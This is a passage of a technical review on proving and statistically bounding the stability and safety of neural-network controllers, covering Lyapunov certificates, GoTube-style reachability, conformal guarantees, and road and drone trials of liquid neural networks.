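| System | State variables | Regions of $V$ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, smaller box | 2 | 73 | 8.3 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 37 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations, non-chaotic setting | 3 | 10,868 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm with neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 |
| Epidemic on a network | 3 | 85 | 7.0 |
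| Epidemic on a network | 10 | 107 | 77 |

The robot arm's controller has 256 tanh neurons, and checking the final Lyapunov function took 143 seconds. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN and Vibecheck, the winner and runner-up of VNN-COMP 2026, both failed to check the same function within an hour.

The ten-variable result is less of an advance than it looks, because that system has a Lyapunov function that one can write down. So do the Lorenz equations in this setting, where $x^2/10 + y^2 + z^2$ works. In the epidemic model, $x_i$ is the level of infection at node $i$:

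$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -d_ix_i + (1-x_i)\sum_j b_ia_{ij}x_j$$

This has the form of the LTC equation, with $\tau = 1/d_i$, $A = 1$ and a function $f$ that is linear instead of sigmoid. None of the rates is negative, so the term $-x_i\sum_j b_ia_{ij}x_j$ can only reduce infection. If recovery is fast enough for the remaining linear part to die out, solving one set of linear equations gives positive weights $v_i$ for which $V = \sum_i v_ix_i$ always falls. The argument works for any number of nodes. If the incoming infection rates at each node add up to less than the recovery rate, the largest $x_i$ also works as $V$, and one can check this condition node by node.

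Readable equations therefore help here, but the shortcut works only if every connection is excitatory. An inhibitory synapse pulls the neuron towards a negative value, so the sign argument fails.

The same equations can also prove that trajectories stay inside the box, which Hyperlyve's own check does not. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified and contrast this with rivals that certify only a region of attraction. But in the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, a trajectory that starts at (1, 10) leaves the smaller box, which runs from −10 to 10 in each direction, after about 0.3 time units. It eventually comes back and settles, but a check confined to the box can't show this. In the epidemic model, the sign argument that bounds a liquid neuron shows that every $x_i$ stays between 0 and 1, so no trajectory can leave the box and the certificate covers all of it.

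### Why the number of regions limits growth

The regions are those of $V$, so a larger feedforward controller adds none, but an extra state variable can add many. Yarbrough and colleagues cite an average-case estimate that the number of regions in a random network grows roughly as $m^p/p!$ for $m$ neurons and $p$ state variables. With 100 neurons, this gives 5,000 regions for two variables, 4.2 million for four and about $2.8\times10^{13}$ for ten. Just listing the regions for ten variables, without checking them, would take about 130 years at the speed Hyperlyve reached on the network with eight inputs.

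The epidemic runs avoided this because a very simple $V$ was enough. Their candidates had only 24 neurons, and few of the boundaries crossed the box. A harder system needs a more complex function. The 19-neuron driving controller combined with even a simple four-variable car model would have 23 state variables.

### Training for the proof

Training only on counterexamples removes failures at individual points but can leave a function that is hard to bound between them. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on small boxes of states instead. For each box, the program computes a proven upper limit on how badly any state inside violates the Lyapunov condition, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. If the limit stays above zero, the program cuts the box in two. The final verifier starts from these boxes instead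 of dividing the space again.

Training also has to reward a large certified region. Otherwise the network could satisfy the condition with a $V$ so large everywhere that hardly any state is certified.

| System | State variables | Boxes after training | Final proof | Certified share of search box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 2.7 s | 8.4% |
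| Planar drone, full state known | 6 | 29 million | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 20 million | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

The last column shows the volume of the certified region divided by the volume of the search box. Designers chose the box separately for each system, so dimension does not explain the whole decline. The verifier had to examine 2.7 billion subregions for the eight-variable proof.

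Compared with the previous best method, which trained on counterexamples, certified training cut the proof time for the eight-variable drone from 8.9 hours to 0.8. It also made the region's volume 164 times as large, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to making it only about 1.9 times as wide in every direction. That is still a substantial improvement, but the shorter proof time matters more to anyone who has to repeat the proof after each change to the controller.

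These systems move in discrete steps, but Li and colleagues worked in continuous time. There, the checker has to bound the product of $\nabla V$ and $f$, and linear bounds on products are loose. They trained $V$ to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, following a theorem by Zubov, and expanded the training box as simulated trajectories reached further out. For the cart and pole, the certified region had a volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier result.

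The proofs took three to four seconds for systems with two variables and 21 hours for the cart and pole, which has four. For a planar drone with six variables, a 58-hour calculation proved that trajectories can't leave one particular set, but not that they settle. For a drone with 12 variables, Li and colleagues had no proof. More than a million sampled trajectories settled, but a longer search often found states where $V$ didn't fall.

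### Stable by construction

One can avoid the final check by building the network so that it satisfies the condition whatever its weights. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, do this for neural ODEs that learn a system's motion from recorded trajectories. They train an ordinary network $f_0$ for the motion, a function $V$ and a positive function $\omega$ that sets the speed of the fall. They then replace the part of $f_0$ that points up or down the slope of $V$:

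$$f = f_0 - n\,(n\cdot f_0) - n\,\omega\,(1-V^2), \qquad n = \frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|}$$

The first two terms only move the state along the contours of $V$. The third decreases $V$ when $V$ is below 1, vanishes at $V = 1$, and increases $V$ beyond that. The region of attraction is therefore exactly the set where $V < 1$. In one dimension, with $V = x^2/4$ and $\omega = |x|$, the formula reduces to $dx/dt = -x(1 - x^4/16)$. Every trajectory that starts between −2 and 2 converges to zero, and any that starts further out diverges.

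Earlier designs of this kind forced every trajectory to settle, which distorts the model if the real system settles only from some starting states. Harting and colleagues tested their design on three systems with two variables each. On an oscillator, it correctly classified 98.8 per cent of starting states as settling or not, against 93.3 per cent for a standard method based on polynomials. On a model of two electrical generators, it classified 96.5 per cent correctly, against 64.8 per cent for the polynomial method.

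The guarantee covers the learned model, not the system that produced the data. In the generator example, 3.3 per cent of the states that the model classified as inside the region of attraction did not settle in the true system. The polynomial method had no such errors, but it needs the true equations.

A network certified after training has the opposite strengths. Its proof can cover the closed loop of controller and machine if someone has a good model of the machine, and its weights can take any values during training. But the proof may be slow or fail, and it must be repeated whenever the weights change. The theorem for the design by Harting and colleagues covers any weights and any number of variables without extra work.

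### One equilibrium, one model, no changing input

A Lyapunov function of this kind covers one equilibrium. Network B, which turns hard to one side or the other, would need a separate function for each of its two stable equilibria. Harting and colleagues leave networks with several equilibria as an open problem.

The certificate also assumes that nothing outside the system changes. Take a leaky neuron, $dx/dt = -x + u$. With $u = 0$, the function $V = x^2$ always falls. If the input switches to $u = 1$ when the state is 0.5, $V$ rises because the neuron now moves toward a different equilibrium. The method suits balancing a pole or holding a drone level because the controller's only inputs are measurements of the machine itself. A lane-keeping network receives a new image at every moment, so it has no single equilibrium on a winding road. Contraction covers changing inputs, but it is a stronger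 condition that fewer networks meet.

Finally, the proof holds only for one fixed set of equations. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods did not ensure the right command at the target state, so the target wasn't an equilibrium and the claimed convergence guarantee was unsound. *TorchLean* warns of similar errors when engineers export a network to another format, because small differences in conventions such as padding can make the certificate describe a different calculation from the one that runs. If the drone's weight changes, the proof no longer applies unless it allowed for a range of weights.

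None of the controllers in these experiments was a liquid network, and no proof required anyone to interpret a neuron. The proofs required formulas that the checkers could bound, and the formulas for an opaque feedforward controller worked as well as any others. Li and colleagues derived new bounds for the slopes of tanh and sigmoid functions. These bounds would also apply to liquid synapses, so the main obstacle to certifying a liquid controller this way is its number of state variables.

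Building stability into a network can even make its equations harder to read. In the formula by Harting and colleagues, the slope of $V$ comes from a second neural network and mixes all the variables, so no variable has a short equation of its own. A designer of liquid networks could instead enforce the row-sum test for contraction throughout training. Each neuron would then keep its one-line equation, but the network would lose any permanent memory.

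## Statistical guarantees from sampled trajectories

Deterministic proofs require a lot of computation for systems with more than a handful of state variables. The group that designed liquid networks ran into this limit with its own deterministic tool, LRT-NG, which could follow a cartpole with an LTC controller for only 0.35 seconds. The group then turned to sampling, which means simulating many trajectories and using statistics to bound the rest.

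### A search for the worst starting point

*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory of Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR). The starting states form a ball. For each time $t_j$, let $d_j(x)$ be the distance between the trajectory that started at $x$ and the one that started at the ball's centre. If $m^\star$ is the largest such distance, a ball of radius $m^\star$ around the central trajectory contains every state the system can be in at that time. The verifier therefore has to find $m^\star$ or an upper bound on it.

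Trajectories of these equations never merge, so the surface of the starting ball becomes the surface of the reachable set. The state furthest from the centre must have started on the ball's surface, so the search can ignore the interior. SLR also goes back to the starting ball for every $t_j$ instead of enlarging the previous enclosure, which avoids the wrapping effect.

SLR picks random points on the surface and climbs from each to a nearby maximum of $d_j$. Around each point it draws a cap, a patch of surface on which $d_j$ provably stays below $\mu$ times the largest distance found so far. The tightness factor $\mu$ is slightly above 1. The size of a cap depends on how much the equations can stretch distances, and SLR bounds this stretching with interval arithmetic.

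When Gruenbacher and colleagues later implemented SLR, it took too long even for Dubins car, a simple car model with three state variables. They blame the interval arithmetic, the cost of the climbing step and the number of trajectories. Neubauer (2023), in *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, explains that an overestimate of the stretching makes a deterministic tool's sets explode, whereas in SLR it shrinks the caps, so the computing time explodes instead. (Neubauer was the lead author of both papers, under the name Gruenbacher.)

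### How GoTube works

GoTube, from 2022, replaces the proven bound on stretching with a statistical estimate, and the climbing step with more samples. At each time $t_j$ it works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random points from the surface of the starting ball.
2. Follow each point, and the centre, to time $t_j$ with a numerical solver. Record each distance $d_j(x)$ and the largest of them, $\bar m$.
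3. Along each trajectory, also solve $dF/dt = JF$, starting from the identity matrix, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The norm of $F$ is the stretching factor $\lambda_x$, which gives the most that a tiny shift in the starting point can grow by time $t_j$.
4. Compare the stretching factors of different samples to estimate $\Delta\lambda$, a limit on how quickly the factor changes from one starting point to another.
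5. Give each sample a cap whose radius $r$ solves
$$\lambda_x r + \Delta\lambda\, r^2 = \mu\bar m - d_j(x)$$
6. Calculate from the sizes of the caps how likely it is that one of them contains the worst starting point. If the probability is too low, draw another batch.
7. Otherwise, output a ball of radius $\mu\bar m$ and go on to the next time.

The left side of the equation is an upper bound on how much further out than the sample a trajectory can end if it starts a distance $r$ from the sample. The right side is the distance from the sample's endpoint to the surface of the final ball. Suppose the starting ball has radius 1, and $\lambda_x = 1.5$, $\Delta\lambda = 2$, $\bar m = 1$ and $\mu = 1.1$. The sample that ended furthest out has a cap of radius 0.06, while one that ended at a distance of 0.4 has a cap of radius 0.33.

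### What GoTube achieved

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube with LRT-NG and three other deterministic tools, CAPD, Flow* and LRT. These are the average volumes of the computed sets for a cartpole with a neural controller, with $\mu = 1.1$ and a limit of one hour per run:

| Controller | Time horizon | LRT-NG | GoTube | GoTube's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC | 0.35 s | $4.5\times10^{-33}$ | $4.9\times10^{-37}$ | 99% |
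| LTC | 10 s | failed | $8.7\times10^{-21}$ | 95% |
| CT-RNN | 1 s | $3.9\times10^{-27}$ | $1.2\times10^{-33}$ | 99% |
| CT-RNN | 10 s | failed | $1.1\times10^{-19}$ | 95% |

The other three tools failed in all four cases. GoTube has a large advantage in time horizon, and its computing time grows only linearly with the horizon. The volumes exaggerate its advantage in tightness. According to Neubauer, these systems have 12 state variables, so a volume 9,000 times smaller, as in the first row, means a set only about half as wide.

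The starting ball also had a radius of only 0.0001. A 12-dimensional ball with the volume GoTube reports for the LTC controller over 10 seconds has a radius of about 0.02, about 200 times the starting radius. Whether a tube that wide is useful depends on how far away the bad states are.

At 99 per cent confidence, GoTube gave the tightest result, or tied for it, on three of five classical systems with short horizons. It is stronger on longer runs. At the same confidence level, it followed the Dubins car for 40 seconds, using 20,000 samples and one hour of computing, while the sets computed by the deterministic tools blew up at about 20 seconds.

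The largest network was a CT-RNN with 16 state variables, which GoTube followed for 2 seconds. Some runs took an hour or more, depending on $\mu$. The paper gives two values for the smallest volume GoTube reached, 0.0021 in the text and $2.1\times10^{-38}$ in a caption. Balls with these volumes have radii of about 0.75 and 0.005, so it is unclear how tight the result was.

### The cost of more dimensions

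Suppose that the starting ball has radius 1 and every cap has radius 0.1. The number of samples needed then grows about tenfold with each extra state variable:

| State variables | Caps needed to match the surface's area | Samples for a 99% chance of covering a given point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,700 | 22,000 |
| 12 | $9\times10^{11}$ | $4\times10^{12}$ |
| 16 | $10^{16}$ | $5\times10^{16}$ |

Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that SLR's running time is exponential in the number of state variables. GoTube still handled systems with 12 and 16 variables within hours because it adapts the size of each cap, giving a much larger one to a sample that ends well inside the final ball.

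To see how much this helps, suppose a linear system with 12 variables stretches the starting ball along one direction and shrinks it to almost nothing along the other 11. If $x_1$ is a starting point's coordinate along the stretched direction, its final distance is proportional to $|x_1|$. On a sphere in 12 dimensions, $|x_1|$ is usually below about 0.3, so most samples end far inside the final ball. Their caps have a radius of 0.6 or more, and each covers hundreds of millions of times as much surface as a cap of radius 0.1.

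With $\mu = 1.1$, the final ball is large enough if at least one sample has $|x_1|$ above 1/1.1, or 0.909. About one random point in 60,000 does, so 276,000 samples give a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one. This is far fewer than the $4\times10^{12}$ in the table, because the distance changes little near its maximum, so a sample need not land very close to the maximum.

GoTube would stop much earlier than that. Its formula for the confidence, which comes from SLR, is

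$$1 - \prod_x (1 - p_x)$$

where $p_x$ is the share of the surface that the cap around sample $x$ covers. In this example, 2,000 samples are typically enough for the formula to report more than 99 per cent. The true chance that the ball contains every reachable state is then about 3 per cent.

The formula would be correct if the position of the worst starting point were independent of the cap sizes. But caps are smallest near that point, and the large caps around harmless points can never contain it, so their area should not count. SLR would avoid the error in this example because it climbs from each sample to the maximum.

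Neubauer also describes a version that encloses the states in an ellipsoid fitted to the stretching. In this example, every sample would then be equally far from the centre, so every cap would have a radius of 0.1 and the formula would be sound, but the method would need $4\times10^{12}$ samples. GoTube may therefore seem to avoid needing far more samples in higher dimensions largely because it counts caps that could not have contained the worst point.

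### What 99 per cent confidence means

The network and the machine are deterministic in these experiments, so the confidence level describes only the tool's random sampling. If the method is valid, at most one run of the tool in a hundred produces a ball that is too small. This does not mean that the controller fails on one drive in a hundred. The confidence level also doesn't measure how many trajectories leave a ball that is too small, or how far they go.

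The published theorem also guarantees less than a bound on every trajectory. It defines the maximum over $m$ points of the starting ball, not over the whole ball, and does not specify $m$. The difference is large in the linear example, where the ball based on 2,000 samples almost certainly misses some reachable states, yet only about one random starting point in 100,000 leads outside it. GoTube's numbers are much easier to defend for typical starting points than for the worst one.

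The estimate of stretching has a similar limitation. GoTube measures how steeply the stretching factor changes between random pairs of samples and takes a high quantile of the steepest changes. This is reasonable for new random pairs, but the surface may contain a steeper change that no pair has revealed. Neubauer gives a different rule for the same tool, an upper confidence limit on the average change. With many samples, this limit approaches the average, which some of the changes must exceed.

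Networks that store a decision are the most worrying case. Network B, the two-neuron example, turns hard left or hard right depending on which side of a boundary it starts. If one starting state in 100,000 lies on the far side of such a boundary, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20,000 samples all miss that side. The tool then cannot detect the problem unless some samples land close enough to the boundary to show unusual stretching.

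#### One time step or the whole tube

GoTube's theorems apply to one time $t_j$. In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues state that the same confidence holds for the whole tube because the tube is a series of the sets computed at each time. This does not follow, since each step has its own chance of failing. The example command in their published code follows a cartpole for 1 second in steps of 0.02 seconds, allowing a 5 per cent chance of failure at each step. If the 50 steps failed independently, the probability that the guarantee held at every step would be only 8 per cent. The real probability should be higher because every step uses the same samples, but the theorems do not give it.

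An easy repair is to allow each step an error of 0.002 per cent. Over 500 steps the errors then add up to at most 1 per cent, which gives 99 per cent confidence. In SLR's analysis the number of samples grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, so this takes about 2.4 times as many samples. The tube would still consist of separate balls at the chosen times, and a trajectory could leave the safe set between those times.

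*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes another option, a confidence sequence, which bounds the probability that a trajectory leaves the tube at any point up to the time horizon. The bound stays valid even if the decision to stop depends on the data, so it would suit a tool like GoTube, which draws samples until its estimate is high enough.

#### The solver

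GoTube computes its sampled trajectories with an ordinary numerical solver and does not bound the solver's error. The 10 per cent margin from $\mu = 1.1$ does not cover this error, because the caps already use it to allow for starting points between samples. The omission matters most in chaotic systems, and Gruenbacher and colleagues describe their Dubins car's trajectories as chaotic.

### Guarantees for a random trajectory

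Many recent methods give up on the worst starting point and make a promise about a random one. The commonest approach is conformal prediction, which *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies to whole trajectories. The engineer first chooses a score, for example the furthest that a trajectory ever strays from its planned path. The next step is to simulate $H$ trajectories from random starting points and sort their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

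$$\lceil (1-\delta)(H+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new trajectory drawn in the same way stays within the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 99 trajectories and $\delta = 0.01$, the position is 99, so the threshold is simply the largest score observed. The number of trajectories does not depend on the number of state variables, and because each score covers a whole run, so does the guarantee.

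This probability is an average over both the 99 simulations and the new trajectory. An unlucky set of simulations gives a threshold that is too low, and with 99 simulations there is a 14 per cent chance that more than 2 per cent of future trajectories exceed it. *pacSTL* (2025) therefore uses both the share of trajectories that may leave the tube and the confidence that the true share is no larger.

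*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) obtains a guarantee of this kind by building a tube from one set of trajectories and testing it on another. A trajectory counts as leaving the tube if it is outside at any of the time steps. If 2,062 test trajectories all stay inside, that is enough to show that at most 1 per cent of all trajectories leave the tube, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong conclusion. The required number of test trajectories is the same whether the system has 4 state variables or 4,000.

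Other methods combine sampling with a model of the system. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) trains a ReLU network to predict trajectories, then uses conformal prediction to bound its errors for every variable and time step at once. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the error of a simpler least-squares model and propagates the reachable sets through time with zonotopes. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal prediction to image-segmentation networks, whose outputs are very large because they label every pixel. The size of these networks shows that this kind of guarantee depends little on the number of dimensions, although they are not continuous-time networks.

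*TubeDAgger* (2025) continues GoTube's approach, using stochastic tubes to reduce how often an expert has to step in while a controller learns. Like GoTube, it bounds each time step independently. Such tubes are a sensible choice here because an expert is present during training and an occasional miss does little harm.

As with the Lyapunov proofs, none of these methods needs readable neurons, and conformal prediction does not even need the equations, only the trajectories.

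### Use in safety-critical systems

Sayed and colleagues, who built the deterministic verifier TNODEV, object to statistical bounds in safety-critical systems because a probabilistic guarantee still allows for an unsafe trajectory. Neubauer argues that the deterministic alternative was often no guarantee at all, because existing tools could verify neural controllers only for extremely short times. When the sets they computed became too wide, the tools also predicted crashes for cars that would never crash. The statistical tubes are tighter and longer, but they give what Neubauer calls "a weaker assurance".

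A valid method can easily reduce the remaining 1 per cent chance of error. By SLR's analysis, going from 99 to 99.9999 per cent confidence takes only three times as many samples. The harder problem is that the guarantee covers nearly all starting states rather than all of them. If the starting states in service are random, and engineers sample from the same distribution, a bound on the share of bad trajectories may be what a regulator needs. It offers much less protection against an attacker who searches for the worst starting state, or against rare conditions that the samples don't represent.

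Neubauer suggests using GoTube to get a statistical guarantee before deployment, then running a faster version of LRT-NG alongside the controller. LRT-NG would switch to a safe backup if its reachable sets included an unsafe state. It is still too slow for this, and Neubauer warns that its computation time would be a new safety hazard.

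## Road and flight trials of small liquid networks

The liquid controllers that GoTube analysed balance a pole on a cart without using camera images. The claim that liquid networks are auditable rests instead on trials in which researchers drove a car round a private track and flew drones in places that were not in the training data. Unlike most of the proofs, these trials tested the whole system, including its image processing.

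### The driving controller

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, trained a network to keep a car in its lane using a front camera. The paper draws on Hasani's doctoral thesis (2020), *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, which describes the system in detail. Each image is 200 by 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 numbers. A convolutional network reduces these to 32 features, and 19 liquid neurons turn the features into a steering command 30 times a second.

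Twelve of the 19 neurons are interneurons, which receive the features. They drive six command neurons, which also connect to one another and drive a single motor neuron. Within this plan, a program randomly chooses the individual connections and whether each one excites or inhibits. Training then sets the strength of each connection.

The convolutional network has 79,420 trainable parameters and the 19 neurons have 1,065, so the readable part holds 1.3 per cent of the total. Even this part is more complex than its neuron count suggests, with an average of 56 parameters per neuron, because each of its 253 synapses has four.

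Hasani compared the liquid controller with an LSTM and a CT-RNN, each with 64 neurons and a convolutional network of the same design, and with a purely convolutional network that had 5.1 million parameters and no memory of earlier images. On recorded drives, the LSTM had the lowest average squared error at 3.17, followed by the liquid controller at 3.22, the CT-RNN at 3.43 and the purely convolutional network at 4.28. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across the ten test sets, which was about 4.

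The road test used a Toyota Prius at a constant 16 kilometres an hour, with the network controlling only the steering. Each system drove five laps with clean images and two at each of three noise levels, though the caption of the crash chart gives three runs instead. Whenever the car went off the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash. At the highest noise level, the random change to each pixel had a standard deviation of 0.55 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

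The liquid controller resisted the noise best. In two examples at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the convolutional network left the road where the liquid controller and the CT-RNN stayed on it. The LSTM's low error on recordings therefore did not carry over to the closed loop.

A leaky neuron reduces this kind of noise by averaging over time. With a time constant of half a second and 30 images a second, it reduces noise that changes independently from image to image to about 18 per cent of its original size. But a disturbance that lasts a full second, such as glare from a low sun, gets through at 86 per cent of its strength. The trial used noise that changes from image to image, which the controller's design handles best.

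### Reading the neurons

Hasani plotted each neuron's activity along the route. One interneuron became active and responded faster on left turns, and another became active on right turns. One command neuron was active on straight road and switched off in left turns, while another made small corrections on the straights. A single combination of the neurons' activities accounted for 92 per cent of their variation, compared with 60 per cent for the CT-RNN and 51 per cent for the LSTM.

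An engineer could use these regularities to spot a neuron behaving oddly. But they describe only one track, which the car always drove anticlockwise. Each lap therefore includes 360 degrees more left turning than right turning, so the evidence is uneven even for the two turning neurons. The plots also don't show what a neuron would do in a skid or at a junction.

The thesis also describes a parking controller with 39 neurons. Its designers wired each neuron for a particular job, then trained only 49 parameters. The neurons' roles are therefore better established than those in the driving controller, which are interpretations that people made after training.

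The designers also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a network's output. Hasani reports that the liquid system learned to attend to the road's horizon, while the LSTM attended mostly to the roadsides and was easily affected by the light. The method computes these maps from the convolutional layers alone, so they show that training with liquid neurons led to a different convolutional network, but not how the 19 neurons use its features.

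MIT CSAIL wrote that people do not have to regard the system as a black box, but plots of the liquid neurons do not show whether the convolutional network has interpreted the image correctly. If that network mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the car may drive off the road even though every liquid neuron responds as plotted.

No published proof appears to cover this car, its camera and its controller as a closed loop. The bound on a liquid neuron's state still limits the motor neuron's output, but proving more requires specifying which values the 32 features can take. A proof that allows every combination must cover inputs that no road could produce, and will probably fail. Restricting the features to realistic combinations requires analysing the convolutional network and defining what counts as an image of a road.

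### Studies that measured interpretability

Later studies measured how readable such controllers are. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, asked whether the liquid equation or the sparse wiring was responsible for this readability. They trained liquid networks and CT-RNNs with either the four-layer wiring of the road controller (counting the sensory inputs as a layer) or connections between all neurons. They tested the networks in a simulator built from recorded drives, with 125 runs per season for each noise level.

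They measure interpretability as the absolute correlation between a neuron's activity and the curvature of the road, averaged over all neurons. The crash rates below are for the heaviest noise, with a variance of 0.2.

| Network | Parameters | Crashes, summer | Crashes, winter | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, sparse, 19 neurons | 1,833 | 11% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
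| LTC, full, 19 neurons | 6,365 | 18% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CT-RNN, sparse, 19 neurons | 482 | 20% | 8% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CT-RNN, sparse, 64 neurons | 1,828 | 5% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| CT-RNN, full, 64 neurons | 8,320 | 68% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The two kinds of neuron are almost equally interpretable by this measure in sparse 19-neuron networks. The liquid equation seems to matter more when all neurons are connected, but that result compares 19 liquid neurons with 64 ordinary ones. Among the sparse CT-RNNs, the larger network has the lower correlation, so size alone may explain part of the gap.

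The most interpretable networks were not always the safest. In summer, the sparse CT-RNN with 64 neurons crashed in about 6 of its 125 runs and the sparse liquid network in about 14, although the liquid network's neuron activity correlated more strongly with the road. The difference in crashes could be due to chance, but the table provides no evidence that networks with higher correlations are safer.

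In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) applied a similar measure to nine types of network, each with 19 fully connected neurons. They found all of them interpretable to some degree, including the LSTM. The average correlation was between about 0.65 and 0.77 in the three best types and between 0.32 and 0.53 in the other six. The designs they recommend extend the LTC with a second mechanism that varies how fast each neuron responds.

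This study correlates each neuron with the network's own steering output. If all 19 neurons copied the steering command, the network would get a perfect score, but the score wouldn't explain how the network computed the command. A neuron that is inactive on ordinary roads but controls the steering in an emergency would score close to zero, though it may be the one an auditor most needs to understand.

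*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) offers a better test. It uses decision trees to link a neuron's activity to the car's situation, such as its heading error and its distance from the lane centre. One neuron, for example, provided finer control when the car was to the right of the centre. The study then removed neurons according to these interpretations and observed how the driving changed. This kind of experiment can refute an interpretation in a way that a correlation cannot. The study also scores different architectures on how accurate the trees are and how much their rules conflict, so it measures readability in each network instead of treating it as a property of the equation.

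### What a clean run can show

Trials test the real camera, solver and car together, so they can expose faults that a proof misses because its model of the car or the road is wrong. But they cover only the conditions tried, and each of those only a limited number of times.

If a controller completes five laps without a crash, and the laps are independent and typical, its true crash rate could still be as high as 45 per cent per lap, at 95 per cent confidence. After 125 crash-free runs, as in the simulator, the upper limit is 2.4 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crash-free runs.

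Repeating runs under the same conditions doesn't show how a network will behave under different ones. In the simulator, Farsang and colleagues recorded no crashes for the sparse liquid network at a noise variance of 0.1, in either season. At 0.2, the same network crashed in 11 per cent of the summer runs on the same roads. Nothing in the crash-free results indicated where between those two levels the failures would begin.

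Sceptics have raised a related objection, that the driving demonstration shows only that a small network can do an easy task. Cars first steered themselves in the 1980s, and keeping to a lane is easy if 99 per cent reliability is enough. At that rate, a car that leaves its lane once every 100 kilometres would do so 150 times a year for someone who drives 15,000 kilometres. On this view, the demonstration provides little evidence about harder tasks or about the rare failures that matter most for certification.

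The designers' work on unfamiliar conditions gives a partial answer. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues used human demonstrations to train networks to fly drones to a target from camera images, then changed the scenery drastically. This is a harder test than extra noise on a familiar track, because a network that has memorised the background will fail when the background changes.

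The researchers tested the drones in forests and urban landscapes, and with images that they had rotated, partly covered or made noisy. MIT News reported that the liquid networks made reliable decisions in these settings and outperformed many leading alternatives. In later work, researchers trained liquid networks in a single simulated scene and then used them directly to fly drones in the real world.

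The flights are good evidence that the networks learned something about the target and not only about the training site. They also weaken the objection that liquid networks work only on easy tasks. They don't establish reliability, because a high success rate over a limited number of flights is consistent with a failure rate that no aviation authority would accept. The researchers also chose which unfamiliar conditions to test, so a network that copes with a change from forest to city may still fail in fog or when a similar object is near the target.

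### A formula in place of the solver

The driving controller's solver takes six steps for every image. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues replaced the solver with a formula in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (2022). Their models train and run between ten and 100,000 times as fast as those based on differential equations.

The starting point is a theorem about one liquid neuron with a single input $I$ and no connection to itself. It gives the approximation

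$$x(t) \approx (x_0 - A)\,e^{-[1/\tau + f(I)]\,t}\,f(-I) + A$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state. The paper describes this approximation as tight and shows a close fit for a neuron with parameters from a driving network. As printed, however, it can be far from the solution of the LTC equation. Take a neuron with $\tau = 2$ and $A = 1$ that starts at zero, and let $f$ be a sigmoid whose input is zero, so that $f = 0.5$. The equation gives $x = 0.5(1 - e^{-t})$ and the formula gives $1 - 0.5e^{-t}$, which is too high by 0.5 at every moment. The formula starts in the wrong place, and it settles at $A$ because it ignores the leak's pull towards zero.

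The model that people train differs further from the LTC. The exponential made training difficult, so the designers replaced it with a sigmoid, and they replaced the fixed quantities with neural networks:

$$x(t) = \sigma(-f\,t)\,g + \big[1-\sigma(-f\,t)\big]\,h$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are networks that take the current state and the inputs as input, and they share their first layers. This closed-form network, or CfC, no longer solves a liquid neuron's equation. When no time has passed, the sigmoid equals one half and the formula returns the average of $g$ and $h$, whereas a solution would return the starting state.

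The LTC bounds do not carry over to the CfC, because their proofs use a leak and fixed values of $A$, and the CfC has neither. A different bound on the state is easy to prove if both $g$ and $h$ end in a tanh. The new state is a weighted average of the two, so it stays between −1 and 1. There is no such limit if the networks end in a linear layer. The bound on the time constant has no counterpart, since $f$ may be negative, and the state then moves towards $g$ over time instead of $h$.

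The CfC weakens component transparency more than boundedness. Each variable's next value now depends on shared layers that mix all the states and inputs, so a neuron no longer has a short equation with physical terms. But the computer evaluates the CfC's formula exactly, apart from rounding, so a proof about the formula doesn't need to allow for solver error. The CfC is in effect a discrete recurrent network, so verification tools for those networks suit it better than tools for differential equations.

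### The attempt to grow

The CfC also seems to cope better with growth. *LiquidMPPI* (2026) uses liquid networks to predict a drone's motion, so that a controller can compare many possible manoeuvres before choosing one. These are the average tracking costs in simulation, in thousands, where lower is better:

| Model | 8 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| LTC | 71 | 283 |
| CfC | 74 | 50 |
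| LSTM | 93 | 98 |

The LTC was the best model at the smaller size, but at the larger size its cost quadrupled while the CfC improved. The averages exclude failed flights, and the results vary widely from run to run. The comparison covers only one task, and better training might help the larger LTC. Still, the results support the designers' preference for compact networks and suggest that adding neurons does not necessarily improve networks that use the original equation.

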